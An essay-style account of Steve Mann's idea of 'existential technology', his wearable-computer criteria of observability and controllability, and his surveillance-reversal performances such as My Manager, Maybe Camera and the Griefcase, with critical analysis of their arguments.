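# Steve Mann's "Existential Technology" and the Wearer's Control over Wearable Machines

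## A computer that its wearer owns and controls, 1996–2001

Steve Mann, an engineer and artist at the University of Toronto, calls technology that serves a person's self-determination "existential technology". Mann has built and worn computers since the 1970s, and the idea began as a rule that the wearer should own the computer, perceive what it is doing and be able to overrule it. He later widened the rule into an argument about freedom and bureaucracy, which the art journal *Leonardo* published in 2003.

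Mann made his first wearable computers in Canada as a high-school hobbyist, for photography. He wanted to walk around a dark scene, light it with a flash from different positions and combine the exposures into one picture. After degrees in physics and electrical engineering at McMaster University, he took the equipment to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1991 and helped found a wearable computing project there. The MIT Media Lab's *A brief history of wearable computing* dates his first transmissions from a head-mounted camera to the Web to 1994. He completed his doctorate in 1997 and joined the engineering faculty in Toronto.

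### Wearables and smart rooms

A wearable computer of this period was a battery-powered machine with parts spread over the body, often including a small screen near the eye, some keys for one hand and a radio link. Mann called his WearComp. In *Eudaemonic Eye* (1997), a short paper for the human–computer interaction conference CHI 97, he recalled that his 1980 version had a 1.5-inch picture tube that was supported by a helmet and fit 40 letters on a line. The keyboard was seven switches in the handle of a flash lamp. Smaller tubes let him move the screen to a pair of eyeglasses in the late 1980s, and by 1997 he was building the parts into ordinary glasses and clothes. Billinghurst and Starner (1999) wrote that the computer equipment in one of the first wearables weighed ten pounds.

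Researchers disagreed about what counted as a wearable computer. At a CHI 97 workshop, 37 people from 21 organisations debated whether a pager or a calculator in a shirt pocket qualified. Bass, Mann and colleagues (1997), in *Issues in Wearable Computing*, offered no definition but sorted systems partly by who owns and controls them. Experts and ordinary consumers own their machines, while in the workplace the employer owns the machine and often discourages or prevents the wearer from changing its hardware or software.

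A rival line of research put the computer in the building. *Smart Spaces* (Becker, Oliver and colleagues, 1996) described ordinary environments that could perceive people through cameras and microphones and react to them, without anyone wearing special equipment. *Smart Rooms* (Pentland, 1996) presented such work to readers of *Scientific American* as a step toward helpful homes and workplaces. Flavia Sparacino, one of the Smart Spaces researchers, also helped Mann with the software that let him use a finger as a mouse.

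Mann (1996), in *Smart Clothing*, objected to smart rooms on grounds of privacy. He also argued that even someone who did not care about privacy would be unable to control or customise the system and would have to rely on an infrastructure that will never be everywhere. In *University of Toronto WearComp Linux Project*, a 1999 article for *Linux Journal*, Mann wrote that someone other than the occupant designs the smart room, and that the occupant often never learns what its sensors collect. He cited patents as evidence. One describes an automatic urinal whose sensor is hidden from most users so that they will not tamper with it. Another describes a video camera that detects smoke and can also keep watch over the area. The patents show that engineers designed for concealment and double use, but not how many buildings contained such devices. Mann's alternative was a computer like a building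 "collapsed down around that one occupant", who would own and operate it.

### The definitions of 1997

The word "existential" comes from existentialism, the philosophy that treats the individual as a free agent responsible for his or her own development. In the CHI 97 paper, Mann set two conditions for what he called existential media. The technology must assume that its user is competent, and it must work with the user instead of acting as a separate entity that replaces the user. His examples were clothing and the Sony Walkman, the portable cassette player, which lets people choose their own music instead of hearing what a shop or office imposes. He said the goal was not higher productivity. For contrast, he cited a wearable repair manual for soldiers, whose designers had cut the controls down to a knob and a pushbutton to keep the soldier on the task. Such a design may suit the task well,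 but Mann objected to whose purposes it served, and he called this kind of device "employer-owned technology".

The same year, Mann described the idea more broadly in a statement for the International Symposium on Electronic Art, which the ISEA Archives hold. He wrote that WearComp is ephemeral, eudaemonic and existential. *Personal Imaging*, his MIT doctoral thesis (Mann, 1997), explains all three terms at length. "Ephemeral" means that the wearer notices no delay, because the machine is always running and its interface stays the same for years, much as people move a hand without thinking about how. "Eudaemonic" means that the wearer and other people both regard the machine as part of the wearer. People already regard clothes this way, so a department store that asks customers to leave their bags at the counter does not ask them to leave their clothes.

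"Existential" is the characteristic that concerns power. An existential device empowers its wearer. Mann's counterexample is a remotely controlled device worn by prisoners, which guards can use to inflict pain. It is as close to the body and as constantly present as a Walkman, so a device's closeness to the body doesn't determine who controls it.

In the thesis, Mann divided the existential criterion into controllability and observability. Controllability requires the apparatus to give the user as much control as is reasonably practical. Observability requires it to inform the user, as far as is reasonably practical, of what it is doing and what state it is in. He illustrated both with an automatic camcorder, which chooses the exposure but shows the operator the effect in an electronic viewfinder and has a well-designed manual override. Mann accepted the automation, which frees the operator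 to think about composition, but condemned "theft of control", which he defined as taking control away from a user who wants more of it.

"Reasonably practical" leaves a manufacturer much room to decide how much control is enough. Since theft depends on what the user wants, a person who willingly hands over control has lost nothing by this definition, a gap Mann later exploited in his own performances. The examples also involve slightly different kinds of control. The camcorder's operator controls the device, while the Walkman's owner gains control over the surroundings and would still gain it from a player with very few buttons.

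### Humanistic Intelligence

The thesis had presented these criteria as parts of a larger idea, Humanistic Intelligence. Four years later, in *Wearable Computing*, his introduction to a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Mann (2001) defined the idea more technically as the intelligence that arises when a person forms part of a computer's feedback loop. The camcorder operator is in such a loop, opening the lens when the picture darkens and seeing the result at once in the viewfinder. Mann compared his aim with that of Douglas Engelbart, a radar engineer in the 1940s who realised that a screen could display text as well as radar images and went on to imagine computers as aids to human thought, but Mann wanted people to wear those aids on their bodies.

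The computer works in three modes, which can overlap. In constancy, it never shuts down completely, and its inputs and outputs are always potentially active. A pocket calculator does not qualify even if left switched on, because its owner still has to take it out to read it. In augmentation, the computer assists the wearer while they are mainly doing something else, such as walking down stairs. In mediation, it sits between the wearer and the world and can filter what passes in either direction. Filtering what comes in gives the wearer solitude, and filtering what goes out gives privacy, which Mann defines as the ability to regulate what others learn rather than as total concealment. A wearer might, for example, share more with family than with strangers.

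Six attributes complete the scheme. Each corresponds to a path along which signals travel between the wearer, the computer and their surroundings.

| Attribute | Path | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonopolizing | Surroundings to wearer | The device does not cut the wearer off from the world |
| Unrestrictive | Wearer to surroundings | The wearer can do other things while using it |
| Observable | Computer to wearer | The wearer can perceive the output at practically any time |
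| Controllable | Wearer to computer | The wearer can take control at any time and override automation |
| Attentive | Surroundings to computer | The device senses its environment and makes the wearer more aware of it |
| Communicative | Computer to surroundings | The wearer can use it to communicate or to make expressive work |

"Observable" and "controllable" correspond to the two halves of the existential criterion. Mann allows small interruptions in observability, such as when the wearer blinks. His example of controllability is a person who has highlighted 50 documents and accidentally presses Enter, so the computer starts to open them all. A Halt button lets the person stop the process. Since the computer was only doing what its user told it to do, Mann's override protects people from their own mistakes as well as from bad machines.

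Neither attribute is much use alone, since nobody can halt a process without noticing it. Mann therefore also required that the wearer be able to see clearly and continuously how the input affects the processing, whatever algorithms run inside. He warned designers against interfaces so clever that they confuse people. He thought it more important for the user to learn the device than for the device to learn the user's habits, which is what engineers often try to achieve. The device therefore has to behave consistently.

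Mann conceded that some of these devices took years of use before they began to feel like extensions of mind and body. That is a lot to ask of the ordinary consumers Bass and colleagues had described, who want something easy to use off the shelf. There was also little evidence in 2001 that the effort was worthwhile. By Mann's own account, he and at most a dozen or so of his students were perhaps the only people who lived continuously in a computer-mediated reality.

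An earlier version of the scheme, reproduced in Cyborg Anthro Wiki's *Mann's Operational Modes of Wearable Computing*, also requires the computer to be private, meaning that other people can neither observe nor control it unless the wearer lets them. An employer's device with a bright display and a good Halt button could satisfy the two main attributes but fail this requirement if a supervisor could watch the same display.

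### A filter for advertising

Mann's most vivid application of mediation is a pair of glasses that removes advertisements from view. The glasses use his EyeTap, a device that makes the eye work as both a camera and a display. An optical element in front of the eye diverts incoming light to a camera. A computer processes the image, and a small projector that Mann calls an aremac ("camera" spelled backwards) sends light into the eye to replace what the camera absorbed. The aremac's focus follows the camera's, so distant objects still look distant. To remove a billboard, the computer replaces it with a more useful picture, using a coordinate transformation to fit the picture to the scene. Mann justifies this by calling roadside advertising a "theft of solitude" that profits the property owner and harms everyone who passes. He says legislation could also address the problem, but the glasses let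 each person act alone.

The filter meets four of the six requirements fairly easily. It is unmonopolizing if the rest of the street stays visible, and unrestrictive if the wearer can walk and talk while it runs. It has to be attentive to find the billboards, and it is communicative if the wearer can send the camera's view to a friend.

Observability is a harder test for the filter. The filter seems to meet the 2001 wording automatically, because its output is always in front of the wearer's eye. But the thesis also requires the device to inform the wearer of its operation, and the better the replacement picture blends into the street, the less the wearer can tell that anything was replaced. If the maker sold the blank space to another advertiser, the wearer would see an ordinary billboard and have no reason to suspect the glasses. A faint outline around every altered surface would largely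 restore observability, but it would make the illusion somewhat less convincing.

The same glasses would not be "controllable" if the wearer could not restore a hidden sign on the spot. For example, the software might mistake a road closure notice for an advertisement when only the manufacturer can edit the list of things to hide. An outline might tell the wearer that something is missing, but the wearer still could not read the notice. Taking the glasses off is a poor substitute for an override, because it also removes every other function they perform. Glasses could also have the opposite fault, if the wearer could easily turn off the hiding but had no indication that it was happening.

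### Software that the wearer can inspect

An off switch on a computer usually sends a command to a program, which may do something else. The filter's Halt command might restore the wearer's normal view while the camera went on transmitting, with no sign of this in the display. Mann's case for open software addresses this problem. Anyone can learn how a clock works by watching its gears, but what a device with a general-purpose chip does depends on its code, and manufacturers commonly supply only the executable version, which people can barely read. Some also strip out the names that would help a reader, or encrypt the program so that only a small part is legible at any moment. A company can then advertise one function while the product performs another, or extra ones that its owner does not know about.

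Mann responded with a standard he called COSHER, for "Completely Open Source, Headers, Engineering and Research". It rules out deliberate attempts to obscure how software works or to stop people from passing on its foundations. Linux met the standard, and he chose it for WearComp.

Much of the article is about science. A researcher who builds on secret code cannot trace the evidence back into that code, and others may be unable to reproduce the result once the product leaves the market. The argument is weaker for wearers, because most of them will never read source code. Mann's partial reply is that an open foundation is valuable even to someone who never looks at it, since others can. That is true, but most people would then be trusting strangers who read code instead of a manufacturer. The wearer may also depend on code that is not on the body. In Mann's own finger-tracking experiments,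 as he noted in the thesis, a distant machine did the computing and sent him the results by radio, so a suspicious wearer would have had to inspect that machine as well. Open code makes a hidden function easier to find, but it does not supply the override.

### The contrast with artificial intelligence

In *Humanistic Intelligence*, an essay for the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, Mann (1997) set his programme against artificial intelligence. He wrote that people should become more intelligent through prostheses of a sort, and that machines should not replace or disenfranchise them. He wanted "smart people" rather than smart rooms, smart floors and smart toilets.

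Mann required that the person stay inside the loop where the important decisions happen, but he did not require the machine to be simple. Parts of his thesis can suggest a preference for simple machines. In his photographic system, for example, the computer could be fairly unintelligent because the human operator supplied the judgment and the artistic direction. But he also wrote in the thesis that the wearer's "second brain" can and should have an intelligence of its own. A very capable assistant could therefore meet his requirement, while the prisoner's pain device fails it even though it has hardly any intelligence.

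Mann did not expect the market to favour wearers' control of their machines. In the Ars Electronica essay he predicted that self-determination would have to compete with the wish to make workers more productive, and he asked whether future cyborgs would be "puppets" on a virtual string, carrying out an employer's orders. The danger was concrete to him because by then he was staging performances in which he let other people direct his apparatus, and sometimes his body.

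## Performances in which Mann gave control away, 1994–2001

In many of his performances, Mann gave himself an excuse that clerks use with customers, that someone or something else is in control. When a shopper asks why a department store is filming them, the clerk may say that the manager installed the cameras, or that the insurance company requires them. In the Ars Electronica essay, Mann gave the related example of a clerk who refuses a refund because "the computer won't let me". The customer cannot see the screen, so they cannot tell whether the clerk is unable to give the refund or just unwilling. Mann called this kind of excuse "externalization of the locus of control".

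Mann (1998) named the tactic reflectionism in *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"*. It builds on détournement, a Situationist art practice in which artists move familiar objects or images into settings where they disturb people. In reflectionism, the artist also targets an organisation, turning its own methods back on it so that its staff see themselves as in a mirror and, Mann hoped, think about what they are doing. The methods he had in mind included the appeal to a higher authority, secrecy, slogans about public safety, and the suggestion that anyone who objects to cameras must be planning to steal.

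### Filming the people who film

Mann made the documentary ShootingBack in the mid-1990s, in stores that filmed their customers but did not let them take pictures. He wore sunglasses with a hidden camera and held an ordinary camcorder at his side, pointing away from the staff. He then asked an employee about the dark domes on the ceiling, or why the store was taking pictures of him without permission. Mann writes in *Shooting Back* that the employee would call him paranoid and say that only criminals are concerned about cameras. When he then raised the camcorder to his eye, the employee would often show great concern. The sunglasses recorded the whole exchange.

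Mann also pursued the excuse with more senior people. Managers referred him to head office, and he was then told that the insurance company required the cameras. In a post to Ars Electronica's online *WearCam* forum thread, he recalled that a director of security had told him to go after the manufacturers, because stores only buy the equipment that is available.

Mann kept full control in ShootingBack. He secretly recorded the staff with his sunglasses, as the store secretly recorded its customers, but he did not yet use the store's excuse for doing so.

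Nearly everything known about these performances comes from Mann, who designed them, carried them out and wrote the accounts. He describes typical reactions but does not count how many employees had them. Rhee (1999), one outside commentator, studied ShootingBack as an art historian in *Mirroring Medusa* and observed that the filming usually provoked quarrels with clerks or guards. Rhee interprets these quarrels as showing how power reaches into small everyday encounters, and the live transmission to the Web as suggesting a way to resist it. Because this is an interpretation of Mann's documentary, it cannot independently establish what the employees thought.

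The main dispute is over how the performances affected employees. Mann reported that when he described his bulkier equipment to guards as a "personal safety device" for reducing crime, they became tongue-tied and, he believed, fell into deep thought. At Mann's 2001 exhibition in Toronto, the critic Rosemary Heather saw footage of an encounter with a clerk from a motor vehicles department. She wrote in *Steve Mann* that the clerk looked "cowed, almost scared" and that Mann's practice only replicated the system it criticised. The footage had no sound, and employees may go quiet either because they are frightened or because they are thinking.

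### Orders from a remote manager

The performance My Manager supplies the excuse. Mann (2003), in *Existential Technology*, dates it to the mid-1970s, when he connected his body to electricity that made it move beyond his control. In one of the later versions, also called My Manager, he carried a computer in a backpack, with a display over one or both eyes and a radio link that let a remote "manager" send him text. The version in the 1998 article involves thousands of viewers on the World Wide Web, so it must date from the 1990s.

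In that version, Mann enters a store that forbids photography, picks out a pencil and walks straight past the magazine rack. He had created a company of sorts for the piece and appointed himself its lowest clerk. If a guard asks about his cameras, he answers that they are part of a company uniform and that his manager requires them to make sure he does not read magazines on company time. Sometimes he adds that he trusts the guard, but that his manager is paranoid and thinks shopkeepers falsely accuse her employees of shoplifting.

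Employees who did not want to be in the pictures received a Request for Deletion form, since Mann said he could not delete anything himself. Applicants had to give their name, social security number and right thumbprint, and declare that the request was not meant to hide a crime, such as chaining fire exits shut. A committee would then decide, and the form included a warning that applying might cause the company to flag the applicant as suspicious.

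The wearer could read the manager's orders on his display, so this device was still observable in Mann's sense. It is less clear that the wearer had given up any control. Mann wrote in 1997 that the higher authority might be fictitious, and a guard had no way to check. An invented manager would work as well on the guard as a real one, and the wearer would keep control.

Other pieces made the restriction physical. In Sight License, which grew out of My Manager, Mann's headgear kept him from seeing or hearing anything until someone slid an identity card through a slot on his head. For Painful Disconnect, Mann proposed that his clothing give him an electric shock whenever he lost his Internet connection. If a guard asked him to step into an elevator, he could then truthfully reply that this would cause him great pain. He wanted to suggest that cutting people off from outside witnesses against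 their will violates their human rights, as torture does.

The 1997 essay presents the shock as something Mann "may also choose" and describes no occasion when he received one. A guard would have to take his word for it in any case. The mechanism resembles the pain device for prisoners that Mann had used as his example of a non-existential wearable. The main difference is that Mann would choose the rule himself. Because he would have arranged the pain in advance, there would be only a weak basis for blaming the guard for causing it.

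### Pictures without a photographer

Raising a camera to the eye shows that a person means to take a picture. Mann wanted what he called incidentalist imaging, in which pictures seem to happen by chance, so that nobody can tell whether the wearer intends them. His longest experiment with it was Wearable Wireless Webcam, which transmitted continuously to the Web from 1994 to 1996. Thousands of strangers acted as his managers, and they could trigger a picture and, in some cases, direct his body. When guards asked whether he was taking pictures, he could answer that he was not knowingly doing so and would have to check with his managers.

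The remote viewers could choose the direction, framing and exposure of their own pictures. A caption in *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* explains that Mann's software combined overlapping images into a record of how much light arrived from each direction, and that viewers made their selections from this record. The same caption describes a confrontation at the MIT bookstore in 1995, when a man who said he represented the store told Mann that he could not take pictures there but declined to identify himself.

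Mann argued that the remote operator was the actual photographer and that he was "merely a robot". This argument is only partly convincing, because viewers could choose only from what his camera had captured, and he usually decided which shop to enter and where to look. He did give up control over the images afterwards. People around the world could copy them, and he chose not to know how many copies existed or where they were. A guard could not destroy the copies by seizing his equipment, and Mann could not recall them.

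HeartCam was a bra with two surveillance domes for cups and a heart monitor that made the camera take pictures faster as the wearer's heart sped up. Someone who threatened her over the camera would raise her heart rate, making the camera photograph him more often. Mann concluded that the aggressor was in effect taking pictures of himself. But climbing stairs also raises the heart rate, so the device would photograph harmless bystanders as well. The wearer could not directly control each picture, though she had chosen to put on a device that worked this way.

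### A camera that may not be there

Mann's instructions for "Maybe Camera" call for a bulky sweatshirt with a three-by-four-inch rectangle of dark acrylic fixed to the front. Lettering around the acrylic warns readers that the shirt may be transmitting and recording video of them and their establishment. The simplest version has no camera, but only the wearer knows this.

In a group version, Firing Squad, the wearers also did not know who had a camera. Mann put working cameras behind one or two of the panels and dummy circuit boards and lenses behind the others. In an essay in *Byproduct* (Jahn, 2010), the curator Kathleen Pirrie-Adams wrote that Mann had his "manager" shuffle the shirts so that Mann himself could not be sure which contained cameras. If one shirt in ten has a camera, each wearer can honestly say that they are probably not filming, although the group certainly is.

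In "Probably Camera", a roll of two dice determines whether Mann wears a camera or a light bulb. He mounts a dark ceiling dome on a backpack, facing backwards, with a motor to aim a camera. People anywhere can steer the motor from a Web page. Mann then leaves the room while an assistant rolls the dice and finishes the assembly. If the total is two or three, the assistant installs a small light bulb, with extra weight so that Mann cannot feel the difference. For any higher total, the assistant installs a camera and checks that it works.

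Two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways. One of them gives a total of two (1 and 1), and two give a total of three (1 and 2, or 2 and 1). The probabilities are therefore:

- Light bulb: 3/36 = 1/12, or about 8%
- Camera: 33/36 = 11/12, or about 92%

Mann then wears the backpack into a record store, preferably Tower Records, where guards had told him the domes on the ceiling were light fixtures. If someone asks what is on his back, he says he is not sure, points to the ceiling and suggests that his may be a light fixture too.

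The answer is honest but misleading, because Mann knows the rule and can be 92% sure that he is carrying a camera. Repeating the performance weakens the excuse, because with a fresh roll each time, the chance of carrying no camera on either of two visits is 1 in 144. He also chooses not to know, since the assistant knows what is in the dome and he could find out by looking at his own Web page.

Mann compared these pieces with the Panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for prisons, schools and workplaces. A guard in a central tower could see the inmates, who could not see one another or tell whether anyone was in the tower. The French philosopher Michel Foucault pointed out that the tower may be empty, so long as the inmates do not know. Mann reversed the positions of watcher and watched. In a version of the instructions reproduced in Wenhart's *Steve Mann, "MaybeCam"* (2008),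 he wrote that a shopkeeper who cannot tell what is inside the shirt must be on their best behaviour at all times, as the customer must be under the store's domes. In another caption in *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"*, he extended this hope to police officers and other officials. He did not measure whether anyone behaved better.

The dice add nothing to this deterrent. Bentham's Panopticon works because the inmates do not know whether the guard is watching, even though the guard does. The shopkeeper is just as uncertain about a plain piece of acrylic, and does not know the 11/12 figure anyway. The dice keep the wearer ignorant so that he can truthfully deny responsibility.

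### Keys that Mann did not hold

Mann applied the same reasoning to a diary. He regarded his computer and its stored recordings as a "second brain", but people hesitated to trust it with personal information because a court could order him to hand that information over. Ordinary encryption would not help if someone forced him to reveal the key. He therefore proposed locking his diary with the public keys of friends and relatives. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a file with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. If his friends and relatives saw that he was under duress, they could refuse to open the diary, and he would be unable to comply.

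This restriction does not depend on anyone believing a story, as the one attributed to the manager in the department store did. It also prevents Mann from reading his own diary without help. He compared the arrangement to the constitutional right against self-incrimination, but he did not report testing it in court, and a court could presumably order the friends to cooperate.

On 2 July 2000, Mann gave up control of the EyeTap he was wearing at Casino Niagara. He normally operated it with a handheld set of keys, which he pressed in combinations, like chords, and C stood for "Capture". Before unplugging the keys, he asked his wife to "maybe" press C without letting him know whether she had. He then padlocked the computer at his waist and gave the padlock key to his manager. Inside the casino, he could not tell whether the glasses were recording or use the controls to stop them.

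A crew was following him that day for Peter Lynch's documentary *Cyberman* (2001). They smuggled in a film camera by hiding it between the cameraman and his assistant, who hugged as they walked past the guards. Casino staff stopped the crew at the top of an escalator and asked them not to take pictures, while Mann kept wandering around in his glasses. By his account, nobody seemed to know that he might be recording.

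Under Mann's own definitions, the glasses were neither observable nor controllable. This was not "theft of control", because he had arranged it himself. But he also wrote that he went on to "make my own documentary" in the casino, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing whether he was recording. Whatever his wife did, he had chosen to walk in with a camera that might be on. In *Cyberman*, an enthusiastic review of the film, Martin (2001) nevertheless called many of Mann's tactics "phantasmic" and "wishful".

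### Sharing out responsibility

Ouijagree (5 January 2001) used an ordinary computer and no camera. When Mann switched on a new machine, a message asked him to accept licence terms that included a ban on trying to understand how the software worked. He and three students placed their hands on the mouse together and let it drift, as people do with the pointer on a Ouija board. Mann argued that because no single person had moved the mouse, it would be hard to say which of them, if any, was bound by the terms.

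Mann compared this to a firing squad in which some of the guns are not loaded. The comparison is loose, because some members of such a squad fire no bullet, whereas all four people at the computer had a hand on the mouse and could see the screen. A software company could reply that all four had agreed. Mann also imagined a larger example that would be harder for a company to answer, in which a crowd of people online jointly steer a pointer to write a program that converts PDF files to plain text for blind readers. Adobe, the company behind the format, would have trouble knowing whom to prosecute.

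Mann saw that the same methods could harm the wearer. In the 1997 essay, he warned that others could abuse My Manager for "controlling or enslaving people" if the remote authority did not act in the wearer's interest. He also thought that remote control of a body raised serious questions about who is responsible for its actions. In the Ars Electronica forum, he called the piece a "negative example" of where he wanted to take his invention.

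Mann was protected because he chose his own manager. The equipment doesn't guarantee that choice, and an employer could issue the same uniform, cameras and radio link to a real clerk. The clerk could then truthfully say "my manager requires it", and could lose the job for refusing.

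## The argument of the Leonardo article, 2001–2004

Mann turned these performances into a general argument in "Existential Technology: Wearable Computing Is Not the Real Issue!" *Leonardo* received his manuscript on 26 March 2001 and published it in February 2003. The online journal *First Monday* had already published a shorter version of the idea in August 2001, in Mann's *Computer Architectures for Personal Space*. He wrote there that he had much greater freedom if he could abandon, or appear to abandon, his autonomy by becoming a corporation.

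In the *Leonardo* abstract, Mann argues that the unprotected individual has lost ground to surveillance technology and complex global organisations. One way to be free in such a world, he argues, is to be "bound to freedom" by "an articulably external force", which means an outside constraint that the person can cite as a reason. Leonardo/ISAST, the organisation behind the journal, gave the article its annual prize, as announced in *2004 Leonardo Award for Excellence Given to Steve Mann* (2004). A jury of five chose it from 17 nominees for originality, rigor of thought, clarity of expression and effective presentation. The prize shows that the article impressed people in the arts, but the jury did not judge whether the method works on a security guard.

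### Why wearing is not the issue

In the article, Mann defines existential technology as the technology of "self-determination and mastery over our own destiny". He had used nearly the same words in his 1997 artist statement, *Existech/Existential Technology*. The definition depends on whom the technology serves and does not mention wearing, which explains the article's title. Mann still thought that wearable devices were more likely to be existential, but he gave two exceptions. Handcuffs are wearable but, in ordinary use, do nothing for the person in them. He had also built a briefcase that he considered very empowering, though it was not wearable.

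*SeatSale: Seating Made Simple*, a travelling installation, shows a technology that nobody wears and that serves someone other than its user. Twenty-three spikes stick up from the seat of a chair. When a visitor slides a credit card through a slot, they receive a "Seating License", and the spikes retract until the licence expires. An on-screen message instructs visitors who do not accept the terms to remain standing. The rack of licence servers that runs the installation is far more complicated than the chair.

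Mann was satirising the change from buying software to licensing it. The seating licence is free, and the card is only for identification, but the sitter gives up some privacy and has to ask a distant company for permission to sit. The chair would be fairly observable, since a sitter would almost certainly notice the spikes, but the sitter does not control it because he or she cannot overrule the licence.

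### Four steps

The chair's owner and the sitter have an obvious conflict of interest. Mann's larger argument concerns organisations in which it is hard to find anyone who admits to having made the decision. It has four steps:

1. Organisations watch individuals more and more closely, while responsibility for the watching recedes from the clerk to the manager, and then to head office, the board or the insurance company.
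2. A clerk can refuse a request, or do something disagreeable, by citing one of these higher authorities. An individual has none to cite, and must give a personal reason or seem rude.
3. An individual who acquires such an authority, or convincingly pretends to have one, can answer as the clerk does. This restores parity.
4. The clerk can no longer end the matter by citing a superior, and has to decide as a person or fetch someone who can.

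Mann illustrates the clerk's advantage with a used-car salesman, who says he would love to accept two thousand dollars but has to check with his manager. The salesman goes into a back room, drinks some coffee and reads a newspaper for a few minutes without speaking to anyone, then returns to say that the manager won't let him. His power over the customer comes from an apparent limit on what he can agree to, and lasts as long as the customer believes in it.

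A second example is less convincing. Mann points out that we would probably be angry if a friend filmed us in their home out of distrust, yet we often accept the same treatment from a large organisation. He attributes this to the difficulty of knowing who is responsible for the organisation's cameras. But a friend who films a guest distrusts that particular person, while a shop films thousands of strangers, some of whom steal. If shoppers accept the cameras for that reason, learning which manager is responsible would not make them angrier.

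A larger gap in the argument is the step from parity to the clerk's decision. If two people can both cite a superior, they are equal only in having that excuse. The shop can still ask the visitor to leave, and the visitor has no corresponding power over the shop. At Casino Niagara, the staff told Lynch's film crew not to take pictures, and the crew ended up waiting outside.

### The company and the insurance policy

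To acquire an authority of his own, Mann founded the EXISTech Corporation, a federally incorporated company, and demoted himself from president and chief executive to Assistant Mailroom Clerk. His byline in *Leonardo* also reads "mailroom clerk." Mann wrote in *First Monday* that the company requires its employees to photograph everyone they do business with. Employees also need permission from head office before anyone photographs them. He published forms, including three about being searched, so that others could reproduce his results.

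The *Leonardo* article generalises the company into a Safety Management Organization (SMO), which requires the wearer to record. The wearer may be under the SMO's control or may only pretend to be. Mann adds that customers who complain usually face long delays and hours on hold when they are given referrals like those he met while making ShootingBack. It is much harder to pass a complaint up such a chain than to pass an order down it.

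The SMO is supposed to give the individual a way to reach the clerk's superiors, which Mann calls the "reverse path". The individual takes out a camera, photographs the clerk and explains that the SMO requires it. The clerk can't solve this problem with the usual referral, and looks desperately for a manager to avoid being photographed. According to Mann, the manager quite often becomes available immediately. He adds in an endnote that this brings him face to face with the highest official much faster than approaching the official directly.

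Mann's account does not separate the effect of the SMO from that of the camera. In ShootingBack, employees became greatly concerned when he raised a camcorder, even though he did not claim that anyone required him to, so a camera alone may be enough to bring the manager. He does not report photographing some clerks with the excuse and others without it, and counting how often a manager came, to find out what the SMO adds. Meeting a manager quickly is also a limited success, since the manager can still refuse to discuss the cameras.

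The excuse probably does more to protect the wearer's reputation. Someone who films clerks without giving a reason seems strange or rude, so Mann wanted a reason that would make the filming look like compliance. He considered inventing a "personal safety religion" whose members had to wear cameras, but clerks might have dismissed the wearer as a religious freak. An insurance company is a better choice because stores also cite insurers, so a clerk who rejects the wearer's excuse comes close to rejecting the store's.

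In the insurance scheme, EXISTech acts as a life-insurance company that charges two cents a year, or one cent if the customer agrees to wear a recording camera at all times. A person who wants to wear a camera chooses the cheaper policy, and the one-cent saving gives them a financial reason to wear it. They can then blame the insurer for the camera, or say that the insurer requires the SMO to require it. Mann called the company the individual's "corporationality", short for corporate rationality.

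### A briefcase that its owner cannot open

The Griefcase is the briefcase that Mann contrasted with handcuffs. He replaced its thumb latches with fingerprint scanners and put himself on the computer's list of people to refuse. Opening the case takes two thumbs at once, and then the computer inside does the following:

1. It checks whether the prints are the owner's. If they are, the case stays shut.
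2. It sends anyone else's prints over a cellular link to a remote archive and compares them with a database of known criminals.
3. If it finds no match and the transmission succeeds, the case opens. A video system documents the inspection.

Instructions on the outside of the briefcase justify these steps in the language of a security department. According to them, the briefcase belongs to EXISTech, so it is part of the corporate headquarters and needs the same protection. The company must therefore keep a log, with fingerprints, of everyone who opens it, including police and customs officers. Mann explains that as a mailroom clerk he only delivers the mail and cannot be trusted with access to it.

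Mann calls the result "submissivity reciprocity". An officer who wants him to submit to a search must submit to fingerprinting. To make himself completely helpless, Mann can handcuff one hand to the case and leave the key in a laboratory or inside the case. He then cannot get both thumbs onto the scanners and needs the officer's help. The handcuffs here serve the person wearing them, which is presumably why Mann limited his earlier remark about handcuffs to their ordinary use.

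The exchange is not quite equal. A search may be over in minutes, but EXISTech keeps the fingerprints in an archive copied across its servers, and nobody can change their fingerprints. The person fingerprinted may also be a junior guard who did not write the search policy. On the other hand, an officer with legal powers can cut the case open or detain its carrier. Mann describes no occasion when an officer agreed to the terms, so the Griefcase illustrates the principle but provides little evidence that anyone would accept it.

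### Trading the device for the situation

The Griefcase and the padlocked computer that Mann wore to the casino were both designed to frustrate their owners. The computer met neither of Mann's own requirements, that a device be observable and controllable. He still held these requirements when he wrote the article, having set them out for engineers in 2001, the same year he sent the manuscript to *Leonardo*. The discussion below of this conflict, and of deception and bad faith, is analysis rather than published criticism.

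One possible reply is that the two requirements apply to the device, while the definition of existential technology applies to a person's life. Someone might sensibly give up control of a device for an hour to gain control of a situation. A shopkeeper who fits a time lock to a safe makes this kind of trade. The staff cannot open the safe early, so a robber who knows about the lock has nothing to gain by threatening them.

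Mann makes a similar claim about Ouijagree, the performance in which four people moved a mouse together. He writes that their freedom came from "our very lack of control over the situation", meaning that no one person had decisive control over where the pointer went. They hoped to gain a stronger position against the software company.

The reply is sound in principle, but the casino visit is a poor example of it. Nobody there seemed to know that Mann might be recording, so nobody demanded that he stop, and he never had to explain that he couldn't. Giving up control of his glasses gained him no power over the staff, and it meant that if he had seen a guard mistreat a customer, he could not have made sure that the glasses recorded it.

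The trade also means that a buyer can no longer infer from the word "existential" that a device has an override and shows its state. Under the thesis criteria, a person could check for both by examining the device. If a device can lack both and still count as existential because of what it does for its wearer in an encounter, nobody can classify it without knowing who arranged the restriction and what the wearer gained.

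### Whether the manager has to be real

Mann repeatedly describes people in the chain of command as either being under someone's control or pretending to be. As with My Manager, the difference hardly matters to the person who hears the excuse, but it matters a good deal to the wearer. A wearer who invents a manager has to lie, while one under a real restriction can tell the truth but has lost the control that Mann's criteria require.

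| Arrangement | Is the wearer's excuse true? | Can the wearer lift the restriction on the spot? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented manager | No | Yes |
| EXISTech insurance policy | Yes, but misleading | Yes, for one more cent a year |
| Padlocked computer | Yes | No, the manager has the key |
| Griefcase | Yes | No, the scanners refuse the owner |

Mann implicitly defends the lie on the grounds that organisations do the same thing. This defence works fairly well against the car salesman, who is lying too, but less well against a clerk who says that the manager installed the cameras, because the clerk is probably telling the truth. The wearer would then be lying to someone who had been honest and who would usually have little say over the cameras.

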